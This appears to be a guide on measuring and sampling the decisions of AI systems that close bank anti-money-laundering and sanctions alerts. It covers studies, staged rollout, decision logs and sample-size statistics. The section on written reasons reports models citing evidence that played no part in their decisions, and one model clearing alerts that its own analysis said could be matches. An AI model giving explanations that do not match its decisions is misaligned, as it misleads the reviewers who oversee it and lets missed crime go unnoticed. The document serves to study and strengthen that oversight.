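Recall matters more than F1 for measuring wrong closures, and the threshold rule had slightly better recall than the full system, at 0.78. The full system's advantage was that it saved analysts unnecessary work. If 750 alerts a month deserve investigation, as at the hypothetical bank described earlier, a system with a recall of 0.75 would fail to escalate about 188 of them.

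These figures may not apply to a real bank. The public data label activity as suspicious or normal, and Torres and colleagues converted those labels to "escalate" and "dismiss". They do not name the language models and made no comparison with human analysts.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested a narrower task. Sanctions screening raises an alert when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The test policy allowed a model to clear an alert only if the name or date of birth clearly belonged to someone else. Huyut created 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of them people on the British or EU list, and gave the resulting alerts to three models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models failed to escalate 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the listed people who had raised an alert. One model escalated only 7 innocent customers, while a rule that cleared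 alerts using dates of birth alone escalated 298.

Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed. Huyut then found that a programming error had given 21 of the listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule was right to clear them under the policy, but the test had counted them as misses. With those 21 removed, the rule missed nobody and no model passed. If a bank tests models against its analysts' past decisions, more than 21 of those decisions are probably wrong.

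The larger losses in that experiment came before any alert reached a model. Ordinary name matching found only 69 per cent of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The rest raised no alert, so better alert handling could not have caught them. Real banks have had gaps at this stage too. Until early 2023, Starling screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026).

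Tests on real cases exist, but their headline accuracy figures can be misleading. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real name-screening cases from TikTok Pay, with compliance staff answering the agent's questions. Only 156 cases were true matches, so software that cleared everyone would have been 98.7 per cent accurate. A headline such as PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases had something wrong with them.

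*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) compares a system that finds money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts, with the rule-based reports already in use. In production, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and a larger share of them proved worth pursuing. This suggests better precision, but analysts also read the AI's descriptions of the cases, which may have influenced their verdicts. The share also doesn't measure how many mules the system missed.

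The boldest claim comes from Cetin Duransoy, US CEO of Revolut, a financial technology company seeking a US bank charter. He said at a Semafor forum in Washington in May 2026 that AI did "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions". American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says* reports the remark but gives no data, method or error rate. Statistical significance means only that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference could be tiny, and it could be in speed or needless escalations rather than missed crime.

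A week later, PYMNTS published a stronger version of the claim under the title *Revolut's AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*, again without data from Revolut. The article also cited results from other firms. One vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, reported that its early users had cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the software closed the right alerts, because closing 80 per cent of them at random would save about as much work.

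### Releasing the system in stages

A bank has to measure the AI's accuracy on its own alerts before giving it more freedom, because no published figure can replace that measurement. Torres and colleagues recommend starting with synthetic data, then running the system silently on the bank's past alerts, and then going live with human approval, but they did not test this sequence. The table extends the sequence to after-the-fact review, for a bank that has already set a limit on wrong closures. The limit should apply to each stratum, which is a group of decisions the bank samples separately, such as those on high-risk customers.

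| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Reasons to step back or stop |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs silently beside analysts | It handles known past cases well, including some that led to SARs | Missing data or incomplete records |
| People approve every decision | Wrong closures are below the limit in each stratum | Errors exceed the limit, or the agent exceeds its authority |
| People review all closures afterwards | Errors remain below the limit, and a drill shows that staff can stop the system and reopen alerts | Errors exceed the limit, or reviewers fall too far behind to file SARs on time |
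| People review a sample | Several months of full review stay within the limit, with no cluster of similar errors | The sample no longer rules out a rate above the limit, or reviewers find a grave error that other closures may share |

During the silent stage, analysts decide every alert without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the AI would have closed 6,000 alerts in a month, and analysts escalated 75 of them. A senior investigator reviews those 75 without knowing which decision was the AI's, and agrees that 60 deserved investigation. The AI would have wrongly closed those 60, which are 1 per cent of its closures. This figure leaves out alerts that the analysts also wrongly closed, so the investigator should also review some of the alerts on which both chose closure.

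Huyut's experience shows the risk of ignoring small oddities at this point. In the pilot, two faulty records had already produced misses that the rule should not have had, and nobody looked into them.

Once analysts approve each decision, their agreement with the AI becomes weaker evidence that it is right, because they see its recommendation first. To keep an independent measure of agreement, the bank can hide the recommendation on a random share of alerts until the analyst has recorded a decision.

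Reviewing every closure afterwards saves little labour, but it lets the bank learn what prior approval cannot show, including how long wrong closures stand, whether reopened alerts reach an investigator and whether a SAR can still be filed on time. The bank can then replace full review with sampling, one stratum at a time, starting with the lowest-risk customers.

Changes to the system can also make earlier evidence unreliable. After a change of model or prompt, the system should return to silent running, at least on a batch of recent alerts. Steptoe notes that an agent's risk can change with its authority or its access to customer data even if the model stays the same, so wider permissions also require new tests.

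For sudden failures, National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists circuit breakers, rate limits and ways to suspend an agent. Slow decline is harder to catch. The Jersey Financial Services Commission describes a fraud model that loses accuracy as criminals change their methods, and the firm notices only after a large fraud. The regulator's suggested remedies include tracking missed cases and increasing human review when performance drops.

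If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, returning 6,000 monthly closures to prior human approval would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 13 full-time staff. A bank that has let those analysts go cannot make this change quickly, so it should decide before sampling begins who would do the work, or accept that alerts will pile up.

### What the decision record should contain

A reviewer can judge a closure fairly only by seeing what the AI saw. The Jersey Financial Services Commission distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, from explainability, the ability to understand why the system reached its result. The record has to provide the former even when the latter is out of reach. For each decision, the bank should log:

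- Inputs as they stood: the alert, the customer's risk rating, the transactions and the documents on file at that moment. If the restaurant owner's company changes hands in May, a reviewer of an April closure needs the April record.
- Model and prompt version: the exact model, instructions and settings, as well as the tools and permissions the agent had. A vendor may change a hosted model, so running the alert again later may not reproduce the decision.
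- Rules applied: the version of the policy in force and any thresholds. He and colleagues date every rule their agent learns and mark old ones as superseded, which lets a reviewer see whether the agent relied on an outdated one.
- Evidence retrieved: each search and the records it returned, including searches that returned nothing.
- Output: the decision, the written reasons and every action taken. If a checker made the model try again, the rejected answers belong here too.
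- Confidence: the score and the cut-off it had to pass. The log should say whether the score comes from a model tested against real outcomes or is only the agent's rating of itself.
- Time: when the alert arose, when each step ran and when the decision took effect.

If a person later overrides the decision, the log should add who did so, when and why, and leave the original entry intact.

The log should include searches that return nothing. In cybersecurity, where agents also sort alerts, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) links wrongly dismissed attacks to investigations in which the agent had retrieved no records. In a bank, "no suspicious transactions found" could mean that the agent read a year of harmless payments or that its query failed. Even the improved agent in that study got about one empty result per investigation, so an empty result is not a fault in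 itself. But if an agent closes an alert without retrieving any evidence, the case should go straight to a person.

For document classification, the log is shorter: the original image, the text the software extracted from it, the score for each possible class, the chosen label and whatever the label triggered. Without the image and the extracted text, a reviewer can't tell whether the software misread a blurred passport or read it correctly and chose the wrong class.

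### Why the written reasons may not explain the decision

A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. Reasons written after the decision therefore only have to be consistent with it. Reasons written first can influence the decision, but it may still have depended on something the model never mentions, such as the customer's nationality.

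A model can cite a genuine record that played no part in its decision, so citations alone do not show what the decision was based on. Torres and colleagues tested this by removing an important piece of cited evidence and running the alert again. A faithful model should stop citing the missing item and adjust its reasoning or decision. The language model alone scored 0.39 out of 1 on this test. The full system scored 0.76, even though 98 per cent of its citations pointed to evidence it had been given. Its design already included similar checks, so 0.76 may overstate its faithfulness.

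Sometimes the reasons contradict the decision. With the faulty records excluded, one of Huyut's models missed 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, its analysis correctly stated that neither the name nor the date ruled out a match, but the model cleared the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the analysis would have found no error.

If the model records its findings in fixed fields, software can easily catch that kind of error by comparing the findings with the decision before the alert closes. It cannot catch a model that misreads a date and then reasons consistently from the mistake, as another of Huyut's models did in most of its misses. To catch that, a reviewer has to check the underlying records, preferably before reading the AI's reasons, which could sway the reviewer's judgment.

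## Choosing which decisions to review

A bank can review decisions chosen at random or those that look most likely to be wrong. Random selection lets it estimate the total number of errors. Choosing doubtful cases usually finds more errors for the same work, but it doesn't show how common errors are among the rest. A bank can do both if it keeps the results separate.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's monitoring system raises 100,000 alerts in one month. An AI closes 80,000 and escalates the other 20,000 to analysts. The bank has enough staff to review 1,400 of the closures.

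### The list to draw from

The bank first needs a list of every autonomous decision that took effect in the period. It should check the list against the monitoring system's count. For example, 100,000 alerts less 20,000 escalations should leave 80,000 closures. If the list contains only 78,500, reviewers cannot select the other 1,500, which may well be unusual cases, such as alerts on which the software crashed halfway. The list should also include closures that were later reopened, because omitting them would hide known errors.

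Escalations should go on a separate list. If the bank drew 1,400 alerts at random from all 100,000, about 280 would be escalations that analysts were investigating anyway. A small sample of escalations can still be useful. The Dutch Banking Association recommends one for models aimed at a new kind of crime, where the bank has no past cases to test the model against.

Alerts closed by software also need a separate sampling plan from alerts closed by analysts, according to Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, a guide from Sphinx, which sells AI agents for this work. Berkovic cites Community Federal Savings Bank, which received an OCC order in April 2026. The bank's triage system had faulty logic and data, and had closed alerts it should have escalated. The OCC imposed no fine, but the bank had to hire an outside consultant for a SAR look-back. Berkovic attributes the failure to a large volume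 of automatic closures that nobody sampled.

A sample's results apply only to the period and population it came from, as the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) points out. The OCC wrote this handbook for its examiners, and it does not bind banks, but the same statistics apply when banks sample. If a vendor replaces the model on the 15th of the month, the bank should list each model's decisions separately, because the old model's error rate is a poor guide to the new one's. If the bank leaves out closures that internal audit has already tested, its estimate covers only the remaining closures.

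Some banks will sample cases every week so that they can still file SARs on time. They should sample the same fraction of closures each week. If they don't, they need to weight each week separately to keep quiet weeks from counting for too much in the monthly figure.

### Four ways to select

| Method | How the bank selects closures | What it finds | Can it support an estimate of the overall error rate? |
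|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every closure has the same chance | A cross-section of all errors, but few from small groups | Yes, directly |
| Stratified random | The bank divides closures into strata and draws at random within each | Enough cases from small, risky groups to judge them separately | Yes, after weighting |
| Risk-targeted | Reviewers pick cases that worry them | Errors of a kind somebody already suspects | No |
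| Low-confidence | Reviewers take the closures the model was least sure of | Borderline mistakes and unfamiliar cases | No |

Simple random selection takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Someone gives each closure a random number, sorts the list by that number and takes the first 1,400. Taking the first 1,400 in their original order would not be random, because they would probably all date from the first day of the month. Another method in the OCC handbook is to generate random row numbers, but then someone has to check for repeats. The handbook's example of 64 random numbers includes 898 and 1,819 twice each.

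If a selected file is incomplete, reviewers should record it as unresolved. Replacing it with an easier case would bias the sample, since the AI may have made more mistakes on incomplete files.

*Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with Rabobank's model-validation department, considers simple random, stratified, systematic and cluster sampling. In systematic sampling, reviewers take cases from an ordered list at a fixed interval, such as every fiftieth closure. In cluster sampling, they choose whole groups at random, such as all closures from certain days, and review everything in them. Vis expects stratified and systematic samples to be more effective in general, but chooses simple random sampling because it requires no assumptions about where the unusual transactions are. The thesis uses synthetic data and does not represent Rabobank's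 policy.

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 4,000 of the 80,000 closures concern high-risk customers, a sample of 1,400 will include only about 70 of them. Dividing the list into strata and sampling each in proportion to its size doesn't help, because high-risk customers would again get 70 reviews. The OCC tells examiners not to sample proportionally where this would under-represent a segment that deserves its own test. A bank can instead review a much larger share of high-risk closures than of other closures, and correct for this when it calculates the error rate.

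The bank must define its strata before it draws the sample, using only what it knew about each alert before the review. Customer risk and model confidence are obvious choices. The bank can also stratify by type of crime, since the Dutch Banking Association warns that a model can perform well overall and still miss one kind of laundering. The rule that raised the alert is a rough guide to the type. When reviewers find an alert that was wrongly closed, they have to judge for themselves which kind of crime it may involve. The association advises against relying on the model's explanation, because a missed case scored too low for the explanation to be meaningful.

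Risk-targeted selection depends on the reviewers' knowledge. They might look at all closures involving a newly popular type of shell company, or at those on customers the police have since asked about. The error rate in such a sample can't be extrapolated to all the decisions, as an example in the OCC handbook shows. Examiners look at 24 of 100 commercial loans and find that the bank has accounted for five of them incorrectly. They may report "five of 24", but they may not conclude that about a fifth of the 100 loans are wrong, because they deliberately included all four loans in the two riskiest categories. All four of those were wrong, and the examiners found only one error among the other 20.

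Banks may call both this kind of selection and stratified sampling "risk-based", so an assessor should ask how the bank chose the individual cases within the risky group. If the bank chose them at random, the group is a stratum and its error rate is usable. If a person picked them, the result applies only to those cases.

### Why a random sample must include confident decisions

Selecting low-confidence decisions is appealing because it directs reviewers to the cases where the model is least certain. For a triage model, these are the alerts it closed with scores just below the cut-off. The Dutch Banking Association also mentions Bayesian modelling and conformal prediction, statistical methods that measure how certain a model can be about a single case. Low certainty can reveal areas where the model had little training data, but banks may find these methods too demanding to run on every alert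 in production.

Reviewers who look only at low-confidence decisions will miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. A triage model learns from analysts' past decisions, so if analysts spent years closing alerts on small import firms too readily, the model will close such alerts with high confidence too. It can also do this when a new laundering method looks like ordinary payroll.

A bank that reviews only low-confidence closures can't find out whether the confidence score works. To establish that these closures are wrong more often, it needs to compare their error rate with that of high-confidence closures. The high-confidence group is also usually much larger, so even a low error rate there can produce many wrong closures.

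### From the sample to an error rate

The invented bank divides its 80,000 closures into three strata: 4,000 on high-risk customers, 16,000 with low model confidence and 60,000 others. If a high-risk customer's alert also has low confidence, it counts as high-risk, so each closure belongs to only one stratum. Reviewers sample closures at random from each stratum and find 12 wrong among 400 high-risk closures, 4 among 400 low-confidence closures and 1 among 600 others.

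| Stratum | Closures | Reviewed | Found wrong | Error rate in the sample | Estimated wrong closures in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 4,000 | 400 | 12 | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% | 4,000 × 3% = 120 |
| Low model confidence | 16,000 | 400 | 4 | 4 ÷ 400 = 1% | 16,000 × 1% = 160 |
| Others | 60,000 | 600 | 1 | 1 ÷ 600 = 0.17% | 60,000 ÷ 600 = 100 |
| Total | 80,000 | 1,400 | 17 | | 380 |

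The raw error rate is 17 ÷ 1,400, or 1.2 per cent. If it applied to all 80,000 closures, about 970 would be wrong. The weighted estimate is 120 + 160 + 100 = 380 wrong closures, or 0.48 per cent. The raw rate is more than twice as high because high-risk customers account for 29 per cent of the reviews but only 5 per cent of the closures.

Weighting each error by the number of closures that the reviewed one represents gives the same answer. Reviewers looked at one in 10 high-risk closures, so each error there counts as 10. They looked at one in 40 low-confidence closures and one in 100 of the others, so errors in those strata count as 40 and 100. The total is 12 × 10 + 4 × 40 + 1 × 100 = 380.

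The raw rate is also a poor guide to whether the AI is getting better or worse. Suppose the bank moves 200 reviews from the "others" stratum to high-risk customers next month, and the AI performs as before. The expected raw rate rises to about 1.6 per cent while the expected weighted rate stays the same, so a manager who sees only the raw rate may think the AI has deteriorated.

The high-risk stratum has the highest error rate but less than a third of the estimated errors. About 100 of the 380 are in the stratum with neither warning sign, and a bank that reviewed only high-risk and low-confidence closures would have missed them all. But the figure of 100 comes from a single wrong closure. If reviewers had found none in that stratum, the estimated total would have been 280, and if they had found two, it would have been 480, so the bank should report the total with a confidence interval.

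A simple random sample of 1,400 would probably have found about seven wrong closures, only two of them on high-risk customers. It would have estimated the overall rate almost as precisely as the stratified sample. Stratifying gives the bank a much better estimate for high-risk customers and finds ten more wrong closures that it can correct.

### Reporting targeted cases

Suppose the reviewers also hear of a new scam, pick 50 closures that resemble it and find that ten were wrong. If the bank adds these to its other reviews, it gets 27 errors in 1,450 reviews, or 1.9 per cent, which is neither the AI's overall error rate nor its error rate on closures that resemble the scam. The bank also can't add the ten to the estimated 380 errors, because that estimate covers all 80,000 closures and so already allows for errors like these.

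The bank should report the estimated error rate of 0.48 per cent from the random sample separately from the ten wrong closures found among the 50 that reviewers picked because of the scam. The bank still needs to correct those ten, and they may justify a search for similar closures.

Berkovic also recommends separate reporting, and calls a single headline rate that blends random and targeted cases "statistically meaningless". That is right for a raw rate, but too strong if the bank knows each closure's chance of selection, because it can then weight the cases as in the example. A computer could, for instance, give every closure a chance of selection based on the customer's risk, draw the sample using those chances and log them. An error on a closure with a one in 200 chance would then count as 200 errors.

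Weighting works only if every closure had some chance of selection. It cannot make up for a group that the computer could never have drawn. When a reviewer picks a case on instinct, its chance of selection cannot be calculated.

The bank can include the scam in the overall estimate by turning the reviewers' hunch into a written rule, such as "all closures with three or more payments to a newly opened account". It moves every closure that matches the rule into a separate stratum and reviews them all, so each error counts once. If there are too many to review, the bank reviews a random sample of them and weights it like the sample from any other stratum.

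### Below-the-line testing

A sample of closed alerts contains nothing about customers who never triggered an alert. Below-the-line testing covers some of that gap. If a rule flags cash deposits above €10,000, the bank might draw a random sample of deposits between €8,000 and €10,000. Investigators then examine each one as if it had raised an alert. If many deserve investigation, the threshold is too high, and the bank lowers it and tests the next band down.

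Reviewing auto-closed alerts is different from below-the-line testing of the alert threshold, because these alerts crossed that threshold. However, a triage model has its own cut-off, and people may also describe the alerts it closes as "below the line". An assessor who reads that a bank does below-the-line testing should ask whether the bank means the alert threshold or the triage model's cut-off.

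FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), one of the more detailed public accounts of a bank's method, describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from the six busiest of its 22 monitoring rules. From 2007 the bank tested those limits by having investigators review a sample of cases immediately below them. In November 2011 staff found that, over the previous year, an average of 50 per cent of the transactions they had reviewed led to a SAR. By the industry estimate quoted earlier, only 5 to 10 per cent of ordinary alerts are worth pursuing, so the bank was probably ignoring activity more suspicious than much of what other banks investigate.

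Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. But the bank had only about 30 investigators, and in April 2012 it stopped the testing. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing the problem. The bank later reviewed a limited period, mostly six-month stretches in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late SARs on activity it had missed because it suppressed alerts. The penalty, which also covered other failings, was $185 million, according to FinCEN. By failing to act on the test results, the bank breached its duty under the Bank Secrecy Act to detect and report suspicious activity. Before testing, a bank should therefore decide what result will make it lower the threshold and who will handle the additional alerts.

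The same case shows that sampling just below the thresholds can miss suspicious activity. U.S. Bank's system raised no new alert on an account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three rules in 2013 estimated that this suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. Much of the activity behind them could have been well above the thresholds, where such a sample would not find it. Banks with such a rule should list the suppressed alerts separately and sample them too.

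If a model raises the alerts, the bank can sample customers who scored just below the model's cut-off. A sample drawn from all customers without an alert would be more representative, but the Dutch Banking Association says this is often impractical because so few of them have done anything suspicious. If one in 10,000 of these customers deserves investigation, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

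The association's alternative is to review cases near the cut-off and extrapolate to lower scores. Suppose 4 per cent of customers in the band just below the cut-off deserve investigation, 2 per cent in the next and 1 per cent in the one after. The bank could assume that the share keeps halving and estimate how many cases it misses in total. The association calls the approach promising but says it relies on statistical assumptions and needs more work. The assumption that the share keeps halving fails if the model doesn't detect a type of crime at all, because customers involved in it may have some of the lowest scores. A small random sample from the lower scores is a partial check, but it will reveal only fairly common problems.

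How many reviews a bank needs also depends on the order in which it tests possible thresholds. Vis compared five strategies on three synthetic cases: cash deposits split into small amounts, unusual profits from derivatives and payments to high-risk countries. A bisection strategy needed the fewest reviews. It tests a threshold in the middle of the range and then moves to the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on whether the share of missed cases was acceptable. Vis recommends testing the strategy on real transactions before relying on it.

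Below-the-line samples have two further weaknesses, according to the Dutch Banking Association. Analysts have little time for them, so the samples tend to be small and the margins of error large. Analysts also often review these cases more quickly than normal alerts, for example without contacting the customer. A reviewer who can't ask the restaurant owner about her €9,000 may suspect a deposit she could easily have explained, or accept an innocent explanation she could not have backed up. The resulting rate therefore can't be compared directly with the hit rate from full investigations.

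The bank should also keep the below-the-line rate separate from the 0.48 per cent in the earlier example. The 0.48 per cent is a share of closed alerts, while the below-the-line rate is a share of activity that raised no alert, so their average would not describe any real population. Neither sample can include payments that never reached the monitoring system.

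## Working out how many decisions to review

If a bank reviews a fixed 5 per cent of the alerts its software closes, it can estimate the error rate much more precisely in a busy month than in a quiet one. Suppose the reviewers find no errors. If the software closed 400 alerts, they checked 20, and the true error rate could still be almost 14 per cent. If it closed 80,000, they checked 4,000, and the rate is unlikely to exceed 0.075 per cent. Both figures are upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence. Berkovic calls percentage-based sampling the most common mistake in choosing a sample size, because precision depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on their share of the total.

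Reviewing a fixed percentage keeps the number of wrong closures that could remain roughly constant. Fourteen per cent of 400 is 56, and 0.075 per cent of 80,000 is 60. If a 5 per cent sample contains no errors, up to about 60 wrong closures could remain at almost any volume. Berkovic calls reviewing 5 per cent of 500,000 alerts wasteful, which is fair if the bank wants to limit the error rate. A bank that wants to limit the number of missed cases has to review more as volume grows. Even then, 5 per cent is arbitrary, since a bank that could accept only 20 missed cases would need to review about 15 per cent.

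### From a limit to a sample size

Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of its closures are wrong. If exactly 1 per cent were wrong, a closure picked at random would be right with probability 0.99, and n closures picked at random would all be right with probability 0.99ⁿ. The bank needs n to be large enough for this probability to fall to 5 per cent. A clean sample would then be a surprise at an error rate of 1 per cent, and a bigger surprise at any higher rate. For a limit p, the calculation is:

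(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 this gives 298.1, so the bank needs 299 reviews. With p = 0.001 it needs 2,995. The OCC gives its examiners the same formula. After a clean sample, a bank can also estimate the upper bound as 3 ÷ n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many reviews. Raising the confidence level increases the number less. In the OCC's table, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence increases the sample for a 1 per cent limit from 299 to 459.

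If the reviewers may find one error and still pass the system, the bank has to add the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a 1 per cent limit, n rises to 473. The table gives the sample sizes for other limits.

| Limit on the error rate | Reviews needed if none are wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
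| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The formula omits the total number of closures, which matters only when the sample is a large part of that total. For example, to rule out four or more wrong closures among 400, a bank needs 211 clean reviews rather than 299.

The calculation assumes that the bank selected the closures at random and that the reviewers judged them correctly. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong closures, 299 clean reviews support a limit of about 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. Reviewing more cases does not remove this problem, but a bank can correct for it once it has measured how often its reviewers are wrong.

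If the bank wants to apply the result to later decisions, the model, the data and the mix of alerts also have to stay much the same. Otherwise, a sample from October doesn't support a conclusion about November.

### What 1,400 reviews can show

The invented bank with 80,000 closures reviewed 1,400 of them in three strata and estimated that 380 were wrong. The 95 per cent intervals show how uncertain that estimate is.

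| Stratum | Closures | Found wrong | Estimated wrong closures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 4,000 | 12 of 400 | 120 | 62 to 207 |
| Low model confidence | 16,000 | 4 of 400 | 160 | 44 to 406 |
| Others | 60,000 | 1 of 600 | 100 | 3 to 555 |

One error in 600 is a rate of 0.17 per cent, but the interval reaches 0.93 per cent, which is 555 of the 60,000 closures. (A two-sided interval leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The one-sided upper bound, which leaves the full 5 per cent at the top, is 0.79 per cent, or about 473 closures.)

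Adding the three upper ends together would overstate the upper end for the whole month, because all three strata are very unlikely to be that bad at once. A common approximation is to take the distance from each estimate to its upper end, square the distances, add them and take the square root. This gives √(87² + 246² + 455²), or about 525. The upper end for the month is therefore about 380 + 525 = 905 wrong closures, or 1.1 per cent, and the lower end, calculated the same way, is about 220. The bank's best estimate is 380, or 0.48 per cent, but it cannot rule out 1 per cent. The stratum with neither warning sign accounts for three quarters of the sum under the square root, even though it received the most reviews.

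### Moving reviews between strata

To estimate the total as precisely as possible, a bank should allocate reviews to each stratum in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of closures in the stratum and p is their error rate. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The invented bank would review about 200 closures for high-risk customers, 470 low-confidence closures and 730 others.

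Suppose the bank makes part of this change next month by moving 200 reviews from high-risk customers to the others. If it again finds one error in the others' 800 reviews, the upper end for that stratum falls from 555 closures to about 417. If it finds six errors in the 200 high-risk reviews, the same 3 per cent as before, the upper end there rises from 207 to about 257. The fall is larger than the rise, so the bank becomes more certain about the total.

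But the bank may also have a separate limit for high-risk customers. If that limit is 6 per cent, the original 400 reviews were enough to meet it, because the upper end was 5.2 per cent, but 200 would not be, because the upper end would rise to 6.4 per cent. The bank should therefore give each stratum enough reviews to test that stratum's limit, and use the allocation rule for the rest.

The rule also breaks down when reviewers find no errors, because p is then zero and the largest stratum would get no reviews next month. Using a cautious planning figure for p, such as last quarter's upper bound, avoids this. Even the full reallocation would narrow the margin around the total by only about 5 per cent, so a bank that needs a much tighter estimate has to review more decisions.

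### Setting a tolerable error rate

Company auditors have long chosen such limits. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a sample to test a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent or less, while one with other evidence might accept 10 per cent or more. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of six large firms. The five that gave figures used limits between 5 and 10 per cent and usually planned to find no errors, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items.

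A bank should not copy these limits for auto-closed alerts. An auditor testing a control might check whether a manager approved each payment, and the PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, whereas a wrongly closed alert is itself a missed case. The limits are also far too loose. By the industry estimate, only 5 to 10 per cent of alerts are worth pursuing, so software that closed every alert unread would be wrong only 5 to 10 per cent of the time and might pass.

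It therefore helps to express the limit as a share of the alerts that deserved investigation. If 7,500 of the invented bank's 100,000 alerts did, a limit of 1 per cent on its 80,000 closures would permit 800 misses, or 11 per cent of those 7,500. The Dutch Banking Association gives 95 per cent recall as an example target for a model with good historical data. Here that would permit 375 misses, or 0.47 per cent of closures. The bank's estimate of 380 misses is just above that, and the upper end of its estimate, about 905, is well above it.

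The OCC tells examiners to choose a lower tolerable error rate where errors could do more harm to the bank or its customers, and a higher confidence level where risk management is weak. Examiners must record their reasons and may not change either figure after selecting the cases. For closed alerts, the tolerable rate should also depend on how many closures it applies to and how likely another control is to catch the same customer soon.

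The error rate a bank accepts from the software should also take account of how well human analysts perform. If analysts wrongly close 2 per cent of comparable alerts, requiring the software to wrongly close no more than 0.1 per cent could keep a worse process in place. The bank can make that argument only if it has measured the analysts in the same way, on similar alerts.

According to the Dutch Banking Association, a bank that uses a model to close alerts must decide how much suspicious behaviour it is willing to miss. The executives who answer for the risk should set this limit, because the review team would be tempted to pick one that its existing staff can test.

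Only a review of every case could establish that there were no wrong closures. For banks that say they tolerate none, the OCC advises choosing a very small error rate for the sample to rule out.

### Rare but grave misses

If 0.1 per cent of the invented bank's closures that month were wrong (80 closures), reviewers checking 1,000 at random would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37).

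The most serious misses are rarer still. If eight of the 80,000 closures concern customers who are financing terrorism, a simple random sample of 1,400 has a 13 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the bank would have to review about 25,000 closures.

Random sampling is unsuitable for decisions where a single error would be serious. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of sampling is not justified, and the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed require or encourage their staff to check every item large enough to matter by itself. Similarly, a bank can list the kinds of alert that would be serious to close wrongly, such as those with a possible link to terrorism or a sanctioned country, and either review all of them or bar the software from closing them. This works only for dangers that the bank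 can describe in advance.

If a grave miss turns up in a random sample, the software has probably made the same mistake elsewhere. The bank should look for the cause and search for similar closures, even if the month as a whole passed.

### Fixed samples, sequential tests and pooled months

A bank can check a system against its error limit in several ways. The simplest is acceptance sampling, which factories use to pass or reject batches of goods. The bank decides in advance how many closures to review and how many errors to allow, and the system passes if reviewers find no more than the allowed number. Under all three plans below, a system with an error rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The plans differ in how likely a system with a lower error rate is to pass.

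| Reviews | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The smallest plan requires little review work, but about a quarter of the time it fails a system whose error rate is only a tenth of the permitted rate. A bank that acts on every failure would often tighten controls unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms its managers may stop taking failures seriously. The larger plans reduce the risk of false alarms.

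When reviewers find one error too many, someone will suggest looking at more cases. Two of the audit firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues let auditors double the sample and accept the control if they find no further errors. Another said it typically did not, because it would probably find more errors. Doubling a first sample of 299 once makes little difference, raising the chance that a system with a 1 per cent error rate passes from 5.0 to about 5.7 per cent. But a bank that keeps drawing new samples until one is clean will eventually pass even a poor system. A system with a 1 per cent error rate is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts.

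Sequential testing lets a bank check the results after every review and stop when it has enough evidence. The method can be understood as a gambler starting with €1 and betting against the claim that 1 per cent of closures are wrong. Each correct closure increases his money by 0.81 per cent, and each wrong closure costs him 80 per cent of it. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because 0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 1. In a fair game, he has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If he reaches it, the bank can reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence and stop.

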